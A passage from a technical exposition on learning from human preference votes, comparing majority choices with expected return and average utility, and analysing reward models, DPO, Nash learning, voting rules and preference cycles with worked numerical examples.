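The same reasoning applies to any number of steps. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the policy for the later steps is optimal, the average return of rollouts that start with an action is an unbiased estimate of that action's optimal Q-value. The majority can still choose wrongly for the reasons in the earlier sections, but not because of a suboptimal policy in the later steps.

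Another approach is to hold votes in every state at once, update the whole policy, and repeat. In the example, the first round would choose a2 at the start and the good follow-up in x, and the second round would switch to a1. If every majority is correct, each round settles at least one more step, counting from the end. A process with H steps could therefore need H rounds of votes in every state, whereas working backwards holds votes in each state only once. However, working backwards requires the learner to choose actions in states that a good policy might never visit, before it is clear which states those are.

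### How a late error changes earlier winners

A mistake in x changes the earlier vote only if it is large enough. If the learner settles on a follow-up that yields 6 instead of 10, a1 still beats a2, but if the follow-up yields 4, a2 wins. In general, if the chosen continuation falls short of the best one by at most e from every possible starting state, the value of the optimal action drops by at most e, and no rival's value rises. The optimal action therefore keeps the higher expected return as long as its value exceeds every rival's by more than e.

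An earlier vote can also reduce the loss. If the learner's follow-up is worth 4, its error in x is 6, but it can switch to a2 and get 5, so it loses only 5 overall. As in the guarantee for PPS, the total loss is at most the sum of the losses from each step. Xu and colleagues also limit the failure probability in each of the S states to δ/S, so the chance of a failure anywhere is at most δ.

These safeguards assume that the majority prefers the better action, and one state where it doesn't can also affect earlier states. Suppose the choice in state x is the jackpot example, where the lottery is worth 1.81 but a noiseless judge of single trajectories prefers a sure payment of 1. One step earlier, the agent can go to x or take 1.5. Going to x is better if the agent will choose the lottery there. But the learner has already settled on the sure payment, so every rollout through x returns 1, and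 taking 1.5 wins every comparison.

Comparing larger batches at the earlier step wouldn't change this, because all the rollouts for each action are now identical. A judge with a linear link, who would otherwise favor the action with the higher expected return, wouldn't change it either. The learner has to correct the choice in x first, and it can't detect that mistake from the votes one step earlier.

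## Many judges who disagree: the majority's choice and the highest average utility

In the examples so far, everyone who compared two trajectories wanted the same thing. When people disagree about what is good, a learner that serves a group needs an aim for the whole group. In this section, the optimal option is the one with the highest average utility across all the judges. A judge's utility for an option is how much that judge values it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

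Suppose that the judges fall into two camps, and that nothing about the options is random:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of judges | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 40% of judges | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| **Average utility** | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A is clearly the optimal option. But the larger group of judges slightly prefers B, so B gets 60% of the votes even if nobody makes a mistake.

The arithmetic is the same as in the jackpot example, except that the uncertainty is now about which judge votes. Let X be a judge's utility for A minus the same judge's utility for B. It is −0.1 for 60% of judges and 0.9 for the rest, so its mean is 0.3 and its median is −0.1. Judges with a linear link would give A 65% of the votes. With logistic judges, A's share is

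0.6 × σ(−0.1) + 0.4 × σ(0.9)

This is about 57% at a sharpness of γ = 1 and about 47% at γ = 20. The majority switches to B at γ = 16.1, where the larger camp picks B five times in six.

Larger batches solved the problem for the jackpot, but they don't help here, because a judge from the larger camp who sees a hundred copies of each option still prefers B. If the outcomes were also random, a large batch would average out the luck, but the judges would still disagree.

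If a learner could ask each judge the same question many times, it could infer the strength of each preference from the error rate, as before. If each judge answers only once, the learner sees only a mixture of everyone's answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that two populations can then produce identical vote shares but differ in average utility, unless the link is linear. For example, if every judge valued B 0.006 more than A, A would get the same 47% of votes at γ = 20, but B would be optimal.

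### When the majority and the average agree

If utilities can only be 0 or 1, the option with the higher average always wins the vote. X is then 1 for judges who approve only of A, −1 for judges who approve only of B, and 0 for everyone else. The value gap Δ is therefore the first share minus the second, and that is also the majority's margin. If 40% approve only of A and 30% only of B, A is ahead on both counts by 10 percentage points, provided that the indifferent judges abstain or toss a coin. Logistic noise shrinks the margin but can't reverse it, because A's share of the votes is

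1/2 + Δ × (σ(1) − 1/2)

Boehmer and Dierking (2026) study elections of this kind in *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings*. For example, managers might choose how to assign applicants to internships, with each manager approving or disapproving of each whole assignment. They note that a weak Condorcet winner, an option that no other option beats, trivially exists. Options with equally many approvals tie, so there may be no outright winner. The majority's choice agrees with the highest average utility because everyone who prefers one option to another does so equally strongly.

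The majority also favors the option with the higher average utility if the judges' departures from the average are symmetric, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove for logistic judges in *The Sign Estimator*. Symmetry means that judges who favor A by, say, 0.4 more than the average judge are as common as judges who favor it by 0.4 less. Standard bell-curve models of taste in economics satisfy this condition, but the two camps above don't, since their departures are −0.4 for 60% of judges and 0.6 for the other 40%.

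Aouad and colleagues use this result to change how a learner fits rewards to votes. Their learner is trained to predict the winner of as many votes as possible, regardless of how confident each prediction is, so it follows the majority on each pair. They tested the method on simulated people modeled on real users, without requiring symmetry. Standard training disagreed with the population's average preferences on 12% of comparisons, and their method on 8%. In that population, at least, following majorities more closely brought the learner closer to average utility.

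### How much utility a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses distortion to measure how much average utility a method can lose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of what the method picks. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility, while one with a distortion of 2 can lose up to half of it.

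With noiseless votes, there is no limit to how many times higher the losing option's average utility can be. Suppose 51% of judges value B at 0.01 and A at 0, and the rest value A at 1 and B at 0. B wins, although A's average is 96 times as high. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number makes the ratio as large as we like.

Gölz and colleagues assume logistic judges who each have their own utilities between 0 and 1 but share the same sharpness γ (β in their notation). They also assume an unlimited number of votes from randomly drawn judges. The cap on utilities matters because without it, an option can win a majority of votes while harming the minority without limit. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, an option's utility is 1 higher than the alternative's for 70% of judges and M lower for the other 30%. At γ = 1, the option wins at least 51% of votes however large M is.

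For two options, the bound follows from the shape of the logistic curve. Let k₁ = γ/4 be the curve's slope at zero, where it is steepest, and let k₂ = σ(1) − 1/2 be its average slope between 0 and 1. Suppose a judge has utility u for option W and z for option Z. If u is at least z, the judge's margin in favor of W is at most k₁(u − z). If u is smaller, the margin is negative and at most −k₂(z − u). Since k₁ is at least k₂, in both cases

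σ(u − z) − 1/2 ≤ k₁u − k₂z

Averaging over the judges turns the left side into W's margin in the vote, and u and z into the two average utilities. If W wins at least half the votes, the right side can't be negative, so

average utility of Z / average utility of W ≤ k₁/k₂ = (γ/2) × (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) uses this two-candidate bound as a step towards results for larger elections. The bound is 1.08 at γ = 1, so the loser's average utility can be at most 8% higher than the winner's. At γ = 20 the bound is 10. In the two-camp example, A's average is 1.75 times B's, so the bound guarantees that A wins for any γ below about 3.2. As with the earlier bounds, the true limit is much higher, at 16.1.

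The bound also applies to a Condorcet winner among any number of options, because a Condorcet winner beats the optimal option directly. When there is no Condorcet winner, as happens when groups' preferences form a cycle, Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most pairwise votes. Alipour and Goyal prove that its distortion is at most twice the two-candidate bound. The Copeland winner W has at least as many wins as the optimal option, so either W beats it or W beats some third option that does. In the second case, applying the two-candidate bound twice gives its square, which is the better guarantee when γ is below about 3.8:

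| Guarantee on distortion | γ = 1 | γ = 4.6 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, or a Condorcet winner | 1.08 | 2.34 | 10 |
| Copeland's rule, from Alipour and Goyal's theorem | 2.16 | 4.69 | 20 |
| Copeland's rule, from the two-candidate bound used twice | 1.17 | 5.50 | 100 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest that a γ of about 4.6 is plausible, because a judge would then choose their least favorite option over their favorite 1% of the time. For very sharp judges, the theorem is close to the best possible, since Alipour and Goyal construct elections in which Copeland's distortion comes arbitrarily close to γ.

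### Nash learning, reward models and direct preference optimization

If each judge votes only once, no method can guarantee a distortion below the two-candidate bound when there are many options. To show this, Gölz and colleagues construct an election in which every pair of options splits the votes evenly. With γ = 20, for example, this happens when just under one judge in eleven values a special option at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special option at 0 and all others at 0.01. The special option's average utility is about ten times as high as any other's, but the votes don't distinguish it from the rest, and with many options a guess will almost certainly miss it.

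Gölz and colleagues compare three ways of training a language model. The usual way first learns a reward model from the votes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the votes. Nash learning looks for a lottery over replies that no other lottery beats. Developers normally limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point, so the table gives results with and without a limit. Entries marked "about" are approximations for large γ.

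| Method | Distortion without a limit | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About γ/2 | About γ/2 |
| Reward model or DPO | At least about γ | Can grow exponentially with γ |
| Best possible with one vote per judge | About γ/2 | About γ/2 |

Nash learning exactly matches the two-candidate bound for every γ, regardless of the starting model or how the learner chooses the pairs. Reward models and DPO are equivalent in this analysis. Without a limit, their distortion is at most of order γ². Alipour and Goyal improved this bound to match the one for Copeland's rule.

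The exponential result comes from an option that the judges see often but the model can hardly ever choose. In an example with γ = 10 and three replies, almost all judges value the first at 0.1, the second at 0 and the third at 1, but one judge in a thousand values only the second, at 1. The third reply beats both of the others nearly every time, but it loses to the second slightly more often than to the first because of the few judges who prefer the second. If the third reply appears more than about 1,100 times as often as each of the others, those rare losses give the second reply a higher fitted reward than the first. This does no harm if the model can choose the third reply, but if the starting model almost never produces it and the limit keeps it rare, training will favor the second reply over the first, whose average utility is 100 times as high.

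This worst case requires very uneven data. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well reward training does when the pairs come from the starting model. They warn that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks language models by fitting the same kind of reward to users' votes, shows new and highly ranked models more often. If it also pairs models in a correlated way, the worst-case loss in their analysis has no limit for this kind of fit.

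### Whether training finds the majority winner

These results are about how well a method serves average utility, which is a separate question from whether it picks the Condorcet winner. Reward training picks the Condorcet winner if the Bradley–Terry model describes the group's votes exactly, because the option with the highest reward wins more than half its votes against every other option. When judges disagree, there may be no set of rewards that fits the votes.

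We can add a third option, C, to the two-camp example. The larger camp values C at 0.3 and the smaller at 0.4, so the larger camp ranks the options B, A, C and the smaller ranks them A, C, B. With noiseless judges, B beats both A and C by 60% to 40% and is the Condorcet winner. But if every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are 0.31 for A, 0 for B and −1.24 for C, which puts A first.

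| Pair | Actual share of the first option | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40% | 58% |
| A against C | 100% | 82% |
| B against C | 60% | 78% |

The fit predicts the wrong winner for the first pair because that error offsets its errors on the other two. Halpern and colleagues give a short general proof. At the best fit, each option's average predicted share of votes equals its actual average share, here 70% for A, 60% for B and 20% for C. An option's average predicted share rises with its reward, so the rewards rank the options by their average share of votes. The top option is therefore the Borda winner, which need not be the Condorcet winner.

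In this example the mistake helps, because A is the optimal option. But the Borda winner doesn't reliably have the highest average utility either. If C were not in the data, training would choose B, even though nobody's opinion of A or B would have changed. Halpern and colleagues note that this sensitivity is a particular problem for language models, because they tend to produce many versions of the same answer, and adding near-copies of one answer can change the rewards of the others.

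Reward training also gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Aouad and colleagues show that, when the differences between options follow a bell curve, reward training finds a weighted average of the judges' tastes, with each judge's weight proportional to how unpredictable their choices are. Someone with a 99% chance of picking their preferred option in every comparison counts about a twenty-fifth as much as someone who picks at random.

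### One label for each pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why reward training works well in practice if it can miss the Condorcet winner. They answer that developers usually have only one person label each pair of replies. Every recorded preference is then 0% or 100%, so a reply's average share of votes depends only on how many other replies it beat, and one that beat all the others comes first. They prove that, when each pair has exactly one label, reward training always finds the Condorcet winner if there is one.

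The proof is correct for the recorded labels, but the winner among the labels may not be the winner in the population. Suppose a different randomly chosen judge labels each pair in the three-option example. B, the population's Condorcet winner, beats both other options with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A always beats C and beats B with probability 0.4, so A is the recorded winner 40% of the time, more often than B. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the three rewards are equal.

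The result also assumes that a reward model can give each reply any reward. A real reward model scores replies to many prompts with the same parameters, so it partly averages different judges' labels on similar pairs. This may bring back the Borda-like behavior that the one-label assumption rules out.

When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose keeping only the majority's answer. Training then ranks replies by how many majorities they win, which is Copeland's rule. With enough labels, this always finds the population's Condorcet winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already process their labels this way. In the three-option example, keeping only the majority's answer would change the winner from A to B and lower the average utility from 0.7 to 0.4.

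### Limited reward functions and starting models

Many theoretical results assume a linear reward, a weighted sum of measured features of each reply. This assumption can make the Condorcet winner impossible to choose. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three replies with a single feature whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward must rank them in that order or in reverse, so the middle reply can never come first, even if it is a compromise that beats both others.

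Training can also fail when a suitable linear reward exists. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a wide class of training methods, including Bradley–Terry, can rank one reply above another that every judge prefers to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their example, in which a linear reward could reproduce the majority's full ranking of six options, but training doesn't find it. The two options that training puts in the wrong order are the last two in the majority's ranking, so the example doesn't show that training misses the Condorcet winner.

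Hollender and Kraiczy extended this result in 2026 to more flexible reward functions and showed that adjusting the balance of the data can help. Later papers disagree about how much this helps. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the right weights make training respect both unanimous and majority preferences, while Nasipuri and colleagues report that training can still fail to respect majority preferences.

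Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a separate correction to each reply's linear reward and look for the smallest total correction that makes the ranking respect unanimous preferences and, where cycles allow, majority preferences. In their one-feature example, raising the middle reply's reward from 1 to 2.001 is enough to put it first. The corrected rewards always put a Condorcet winner first. However, the corrections exist only for replies in the training data, so only the linear part can score new replies. On a dataset with labels from individual people, a version designed to improve the linear part violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than linear Bradley–Terry training.

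With DPO, the starting model matters too. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, treat it as a voting rule whose result is a lottery over replies. Each reply's final probability is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / b)

where the reward comes from the Bradley–Terry fit and b is a setting that keeps the model close to its starting point. If every judge ranks all the replies and the starting probabilities are equal, DPO ranks the replies by their Borda scores. Otherwise it may not. Suppose that the starting model chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With b = 1, DPO changes these to 0.42, 0.52 and 0.06, so B remains the most likely reply, although A has the highest reward. With b = 0.1, A's probability rises to 0.93. DPO can therefore favor the Condorcet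 winner just because the starting model did.

Holliday and colleagues find that DPO has one property people would expect of a voting rule, which is that a reply's probability never falls when judges move it up in their rankings. Nash learning lacks this property when its setting for staying close to the starting model is too weak.

### Which aim suits a group

The main argument for average utility is that it reflects how much people care. Choosing B over A raises utility by 0.1 for each judge in the larger camp and lowers it by 0.9 for each judge in the smaller camp. Aouad and colleagues note that adding up utilities has been the predominant approach in welfare economics since a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed, roughly, that if individuals and the group all choose consistently between lotteries, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the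 group must be maximizing a weighted sum of individual utilities.

The argument for the majority winner starts with the difficulty of comparing utilities between people. A judge's 0.9 is on that judge's own scale, and it is hard to establish that it means nine times as much as another judge's 0.1. Majority voting doesn't need this comparison, and it gives no one extra influence for having, or claiming to have, stronger feelings. The option with the highest average utility can also be a poor one for most judges. In the election where every vote is a tie, the optimal option is worth nothing to more than ten judges in eleven. Zoghi and colleagues argue that most users prefer the Condorcet winner to any given rival, which is a persuasive reason to choose it in such a case. Xiao and colleagues likewise treat respect for some form of majority as a basic requirement for a good rule.

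The majority's choice is harder to defend in the two-camp example, because B leaves 40% of judges with a utility of 0.1, whereas A leaves nobody below 0.5. Someone who cares most about the worst-off would therefore choose A, which also has the higher average utility. But maximizing average utility doesn't always protect the worst-off. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but many people would consider the first fairer. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a diverse population.

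*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* makes a different criticism, that under both reward training and Nash learning a group with 51% support can get its way all the time. It proposes choosing each option with a probability that at least partly reflects the share of people who rank it first. Exactly proportional choice would pick B 60% of the time and A 40%, for an average utility of 0.52. Different populations can produce the same pairwise votes, so a learner can't always work out these shares from the votes. The method therefore estimates which shares are possible. It also has a setting that moves the result gradually from proportional choice towards the Condorcet winner.

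A chatbot can avoid part of the conflict by giving different people different answers, which a town choosing between a park and a library can't do. If each camp got its own favorite, the average utility would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.76, higher than either option alone would give. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for doing this when the system knows which groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. The method's distortion matches the best possible for every group at once, given enough data, and gets close to 1 for groups whose members share a favorite.

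They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated vote per person and measuring utility with separate ratings. For the group that did worst, the average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning.

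## Actions that beat one another in a circle

In the examples so far, some action has always won the vote, even if it was the wrong one. With three or more actions, every action may lose to another, in which case there is no Condorcet winner and the optimal action can't be one.

### Three actions with no winner

Suppose each of three actions has three equally likely returns. A gives 2, 4 or 9, B gives 1, 6 or 8, and C gives 3, 5 or 7, so each has an expected return of 5. A noiseless judge compares one trajectory from each of two actions. A's 9 beats all of B's returns, and its 2 and 4 beat B's 1, so A wins five of the nine equally likely pairings. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability, 5/9.

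Now raise A's best return from 9 to 12. It was already the highest return of all, so no comparison changes, but A is now the optimal action:

| | A | B | C | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 5/9 | 4/9 | 6 |
| **B** | 4/9 | – | 5/9 | 5 |
| **C** | 5/9 | 4/9 | – | 5 |

The same votes could also come from a process in which B or C is best. If A's best return stayed at 9, raising B's 8 to 8.9 would give B the highest average return, and raising C's 7 to 7.9 instead would give C the highest, again without changing any comparison.

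A cycle is visible in the votes, unlike the problem in the jackpot example, where Zhang and colleagues' BSAD algorithm settled quickly on the wrong action. With a cycle, BSAD would almost certainly never settle, because no action wins at least half its duels against every rival. A learner that still needs an answer can use a lottery or an average score instead of looking for a majority winner.

The repairs from the earlier sections work on this cycle. A judge with a linear link prefers A to both rivals, and so does a logistic judge with a sharpness γ below about 0.76. Comparing batches of two trajectories is also enough, because A then beats B 53% of the time and C 54% of the time, even if every tie counts against A.

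### A cycle in a two-step process

Xu and colleagues prove that such cycles can occur in a Markov decision process. Their Proposition 1 says that, with noiseless comparisons, there is a process with three policies that each lose to one of the others from the same state. The proof is a process with six states and two steps, in which only the first action matters:

| First action | Return | Expected return |
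|---|---|---|
| a0 | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 |
| a1 | always 0.02 | 0.02 |
| a2 | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |

Action a1 always gives a reward of 0.02, so it beats a0 whenever a0 misses its large reward, which happens 80% of the time. a2 beats a1 60% of the time. But a2 beats a0 only when a2 succeeds and a0 fails, which has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so a0 wins the other 52% of their comparisons.

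Xu and colleagues say the result shows that there may be no unique optimal policy, which is true if "optimal" means preferred by a majority. By expected return, a2 is the best first action, but the votes don't identify it. Their Assumption 1 rules out cycles because it makes every vote follow the order of the values.

### How strong a cycle can be

Mathematicians study the same effect with dice. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) credits Steinhaus and Trybuła with first noticing, in 1959, that three independent random quantities can each beat the next more than half the time, with the last beating the first. The best-known example is Bradley Efron's set of four dice, in which each die beats the next with probability 2/3.

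There is a limit to how lopsided the votes in a cycle can be. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, give a condition that Trybuła found for three options. Let x be the smallest of the three winning shares, and y and z the other two. If all three are above one half and ties are impossible, independent returns can produce the cycle exactly when

x + yz ≤ 1

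The cycle of A, B and C is well inside the limit, at 5/9 + 25/81 ≈ 0.86. Xu and colleagues' example is exactly at the limit, at 0.52 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1, so none of its three majorities could grow unless another shrank. If all three majorities have the same share x, the condition becomes x + x² ≤ 1, and the largest possible share is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. Changing both the 0.8 and the 0.6 in Xu and colleagues' process to 0.618 gives three majorities of about this size.

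A cycle can include a very large majority only if its other majorities are small. If one action beats another 90% of the time, as in the jackpot example, the other two majorities in a three-way cycle must both be below 56%.

Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculate that independent returns can produce about 63% of all possible triples of vote shares. Only about one in 28 of those triples is a cycle, counting both directions. Cycles may occur more or less often than that in practice, because real processes don't produce all triples equally often.

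Longer cycles can be stronger. For n options with independent returns, the weakest majority in the cycle can be as large as

1 − 1 / (4 cos²(π/(n + 2)))

*Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) compares this case with one in which the quantities can depend on each other, as they do when the same voter values every option. The limit is then (n − 1)/n. A voter who ranks the options can agree with at most n − 1 of the n results in a cycle, so the average share can't exceed (n − 1)/n.

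| Options in the cycle | Limit for independent returns | Limit for voters with rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 75% |
| 10 | 73.2% | 90% |
| No limit on the number | 75% | 100% |

### Cycles from disagreement

Condorcet's own example needs no chance at all. Three voters rank three options, and each option beats the next by two votes to one. The utilities below are one way to fill in how much the voters care:

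| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Voter 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | B, C, A |
| Voter 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | C, A, B |
| **Average utility** | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 | |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A has by far the highest average utility but loses to C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* gives the vote shares for any mixture of these three rankings, and the majority preferences form a cycle whenever each ranking is held by less than half of the population.

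Larger batches broke the first cycle in this section, but they can't break this one, because the judges would still disagree. A learner therefore needs to know which kind of cycle it has found, and the vote shares are sometimes enough to tell. If all the judges want the same thing and judge without noise, chance in the process can't raise x + yz above 1. In Condorcet's example the sum is 2/3 + 4/9 = 1.11, so chance in the process alone can't explain the cycle for such judges. The same limit holds if they are all logistic judges with the same sharpness, because logistic noise in the votes is equivalent to adding independent noise to each return.

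A weaker cycle could come from either chance or disagreement among judges. For example, 27 judges could compare three options whose outcomes involve no chance. If each judge's utilities for the options were a different combination of one of A's three returns, one of B's and one of C's, their votes would split 5 to 4 on every pair, as in the first example. To tell the two causes apart, the learner has to record who cast each vote and which trajectories they saw. When chance causes the cycle, a noiseless judge's preferences between trajectories never cycle, since a return of 12 always beats 8 and 8 always beats 7. When the cause is disagreement, each person's preferences are consistent and the cycle appears only when the learner pools them.

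### Cycles and reward models

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when a reward model, which gives each response a number, can represent majority preferences. They require only that the response preferred by the majority in each pair gets the higher reward, whatever the size of the majority. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a model exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. A cycle makes this impossible because, for example, A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. Without cycles, the majority preferences put the responses in a single order, and any rewards that decrease along that order will work.

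Checking for cycles of three is enough, because the actions in any longer cycle include three that form one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

This condition is stricter than necessary for a learner that only has to find the best option. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three of four responses form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. No reward model represents all the majorities, but the fourth response is still a Condorcet winner. If there are no ties, there is always a cycle when no response is a Condorcet winner.

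The theorem also applies differently to the two kinds of cycle. When chance causes the cycle, no set of numbers for the actions fits the majorities, but the trajectories' returns fit every comparison. A learner that can work out those returns can average them for each action to find the optimal one. When the cycle comes from people disagreeing about fixed responses, there is no lower level, like that of trajectories, at which a single set of numbers fits everyone's preferences.

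### How likely cycles are in theory

Liu and colleagues then argue that cycles are almost inevitable when there are many responses. In their model, each response i has a positive weight λᵢ, and each labeler produces a ranking at random. The labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely. For at least three labelers and weights between two fixed positive limits, they prove that

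P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where n is the number of responses, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of labelers and the limits on the weights.

Cycles become common as the number of responses grows. Three labelers can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 equally likely combinations, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so they contain almost seven three-response cycles on average. A Condorcet winner also becomes less likely as the number of responses grows, but much more slowly. With three labelers, its probability is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely.

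The main weakness of this argument is that the number of labelers stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Under the model, a randomly chosen labeler prefers response i to response j with probability

λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with ln λ as the reward. In the whole population, the response with the higher weight always has the majority, so there are no cycles. Cycles arise because the majority of a small panel can differ from the majority of the population. If one response has twice the weight of another, two thirds of the population prefer it, but the majority of a panel of three prefers it only 74% of the time. The theorem is good evidence that a few labelers will produce cycles among many responses, but not that the population has cyclic preferences.

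Other parts of the model are also doubtful. It assumes that labelers choose at random and independently, so two people who agree on one question are no more likely to agree on the next. Real opinions often have more structure. If the options lie along a line, such as from cautious to bold, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal, majorities can't cycle. The limits on the weights also exclude a response that gets further ahead as the number of alternatives grows. Liu and colleagues point out that, in practice, labelers usually rank only a few responses.

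For three responses, they also drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random, instead of the rankings themselves. About 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle. These cycles are in the population, so a larger panel wouldn't remove them. If every ranking is equally likely and the electorate is very large, the classical figure for the probability of a cycle is 8.8%. It falls to between 5% and 6% if voters can also be indifferent between options.

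### How often cycles occur in real data

The clearest measurement is still Zoghi and colleagues' search experiment, in which almost every subset of ranking methods had a Condorcet winner even though cycles were common. Most of the cycles must therefore have been among methods below the top one, where they would seldom have hindered a learner looking only for a winner.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) mentions that another web search dataset, Microsoft's MSLR-WEB10k, has no Condorcet winner. If there are no ties, it must contain at least one cycle, but we can't infer from this how common cycles are. The dataset consists of relevance ratings for web pages, not votes, so whether there is a winner can depend on which ranking methods researchers compare and how they simulate users' clicks.

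For language models, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* cites studies that observed cycles in human feedback and in labels produced by other language models. These observations show that cycles exist, but not how common they are. Political scientists have also found some cycles in real electorates, though they seem to be rare.

Small samples can produce cycles that don't exist in the population. If three options are equally good and the majority on each pair is effectively a coin toss, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. About 300 votes on a pair are needed to distinguish a 5/9 majority from a coin toss at the usual 95% level. A dataset with one label per pair isn't enough to tell whether a cycle exists in the population or only in the sample.

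The earlier conditions for the optimal action to win give some idea of where to expect cycles among actions in a decision process. A cycle can include the optimal action only if returns vary a lot compared with the value gap between that action and at least one rival, and the return distributions have different shapes.

### Preferences without cycles can still leave no optimal policy

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) show in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that a decision process can lack an optimal policy even when preferences never cycle. They define the goal without rewards, using a preference between any two probability distributions over trajectories. A policy is optimal if, from every point the agent can reach, no other policy leads to a strictly preferred distribution.

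The counterexample has two actions, which we can call "wait" and "press", and a light that is green or red. The light starts green, the agent acts, the light turns green or red with equal probability, and the agent acts again. The preference depends on the expected number of presses. If the run is certain to begin with a wait followed by a green light, a higher expected number is better. Otherwise, a lower one is better. Every distribution over runs gets a score, so the preferences between distributions can't cycle.

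At the start, nothing guarantees a green light after the first action, so the best plan is never to press. But once the agent has waited and seen green, the beginning of the run is certain, and pressing becomes better. The table gives the scores for a policy that waits everywhere else:

| Action after waiting and seeing green | Score from the start | Score from that point |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
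| Press | −0.5 | 1 |

No policy can be best from both points, so there is no optimal policy.

The missing condition is consistency. If lottery Y is at least as good as lottery X, consistency requires Y to remain at least as good when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. In the example, pressing after green is better by itself but worse when mixed with the possibility of a red light.

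Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if the preferences cover every pair of distributions, never cycle and are consistent, there is an optimal policy that needs no randomness, and the agent can find it by working backwards from the last step. This holds even when the goal isn't to maximize an expected reward. For example, an agent could maximize one expected score and use a second only to break ties. A single reward function generally can't express that goal, but there is always an optimal policy for it.

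Majority votes can violate consistency as well as form cycles. Suppose that an agent has a 50% chance of reaching a state where it must choose between A and B from the first example. Otherwise it receives one of C's returns, whatever its policy. In that state, A beats B with probability 5/9. But if a noiseless judge compares whole runs from the start, the policy that chooses A wins only

(5/9 + 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/2) / 4 = 48.6%

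of the time, with ties split equally. The four terms cover the cases in which both runs reach the state, only one of them does, or neither does. A method that works backwards would choose A, while a vote between whole policies would choose B. Expected return can't produce this conflict, because the part that both policies share cancels out. It favors A by 1 in the state and by 0.5 from the start.

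## Other winners that always exist, and whether they help

A learner that finds a cycle has no majority winner to choose. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) describes three responses. Some researchers, including Xu and colleagues, assume that cycles can't occur. Others use a voting rule that always produces a winner, such as Borda's or Copeland's. More recent work looks for a lottery over the options such that no single option beats the lottery. The last two responses deal with cycles, but they may not help when the majority clearly prefers the wrong action.

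### The Borda winner

With K options, the Borda score of option i is its average preference probability against the others:

B(i) = [ sum of p(i, j) over all j other than i ] / (K − 1)

The Borda score of option i is the probability that i beats an opponent chosen at random from the other options. The Borda winner is the option with the highest score. There is always at least one, but there may be a tie.

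In the three-action cycle from the previous section, each action beats one rival with probability 5/9 and loses to the other with the same probability. All three therefore tie with a score of 1/2, even though A has an expected return of 6 and the others have 5.

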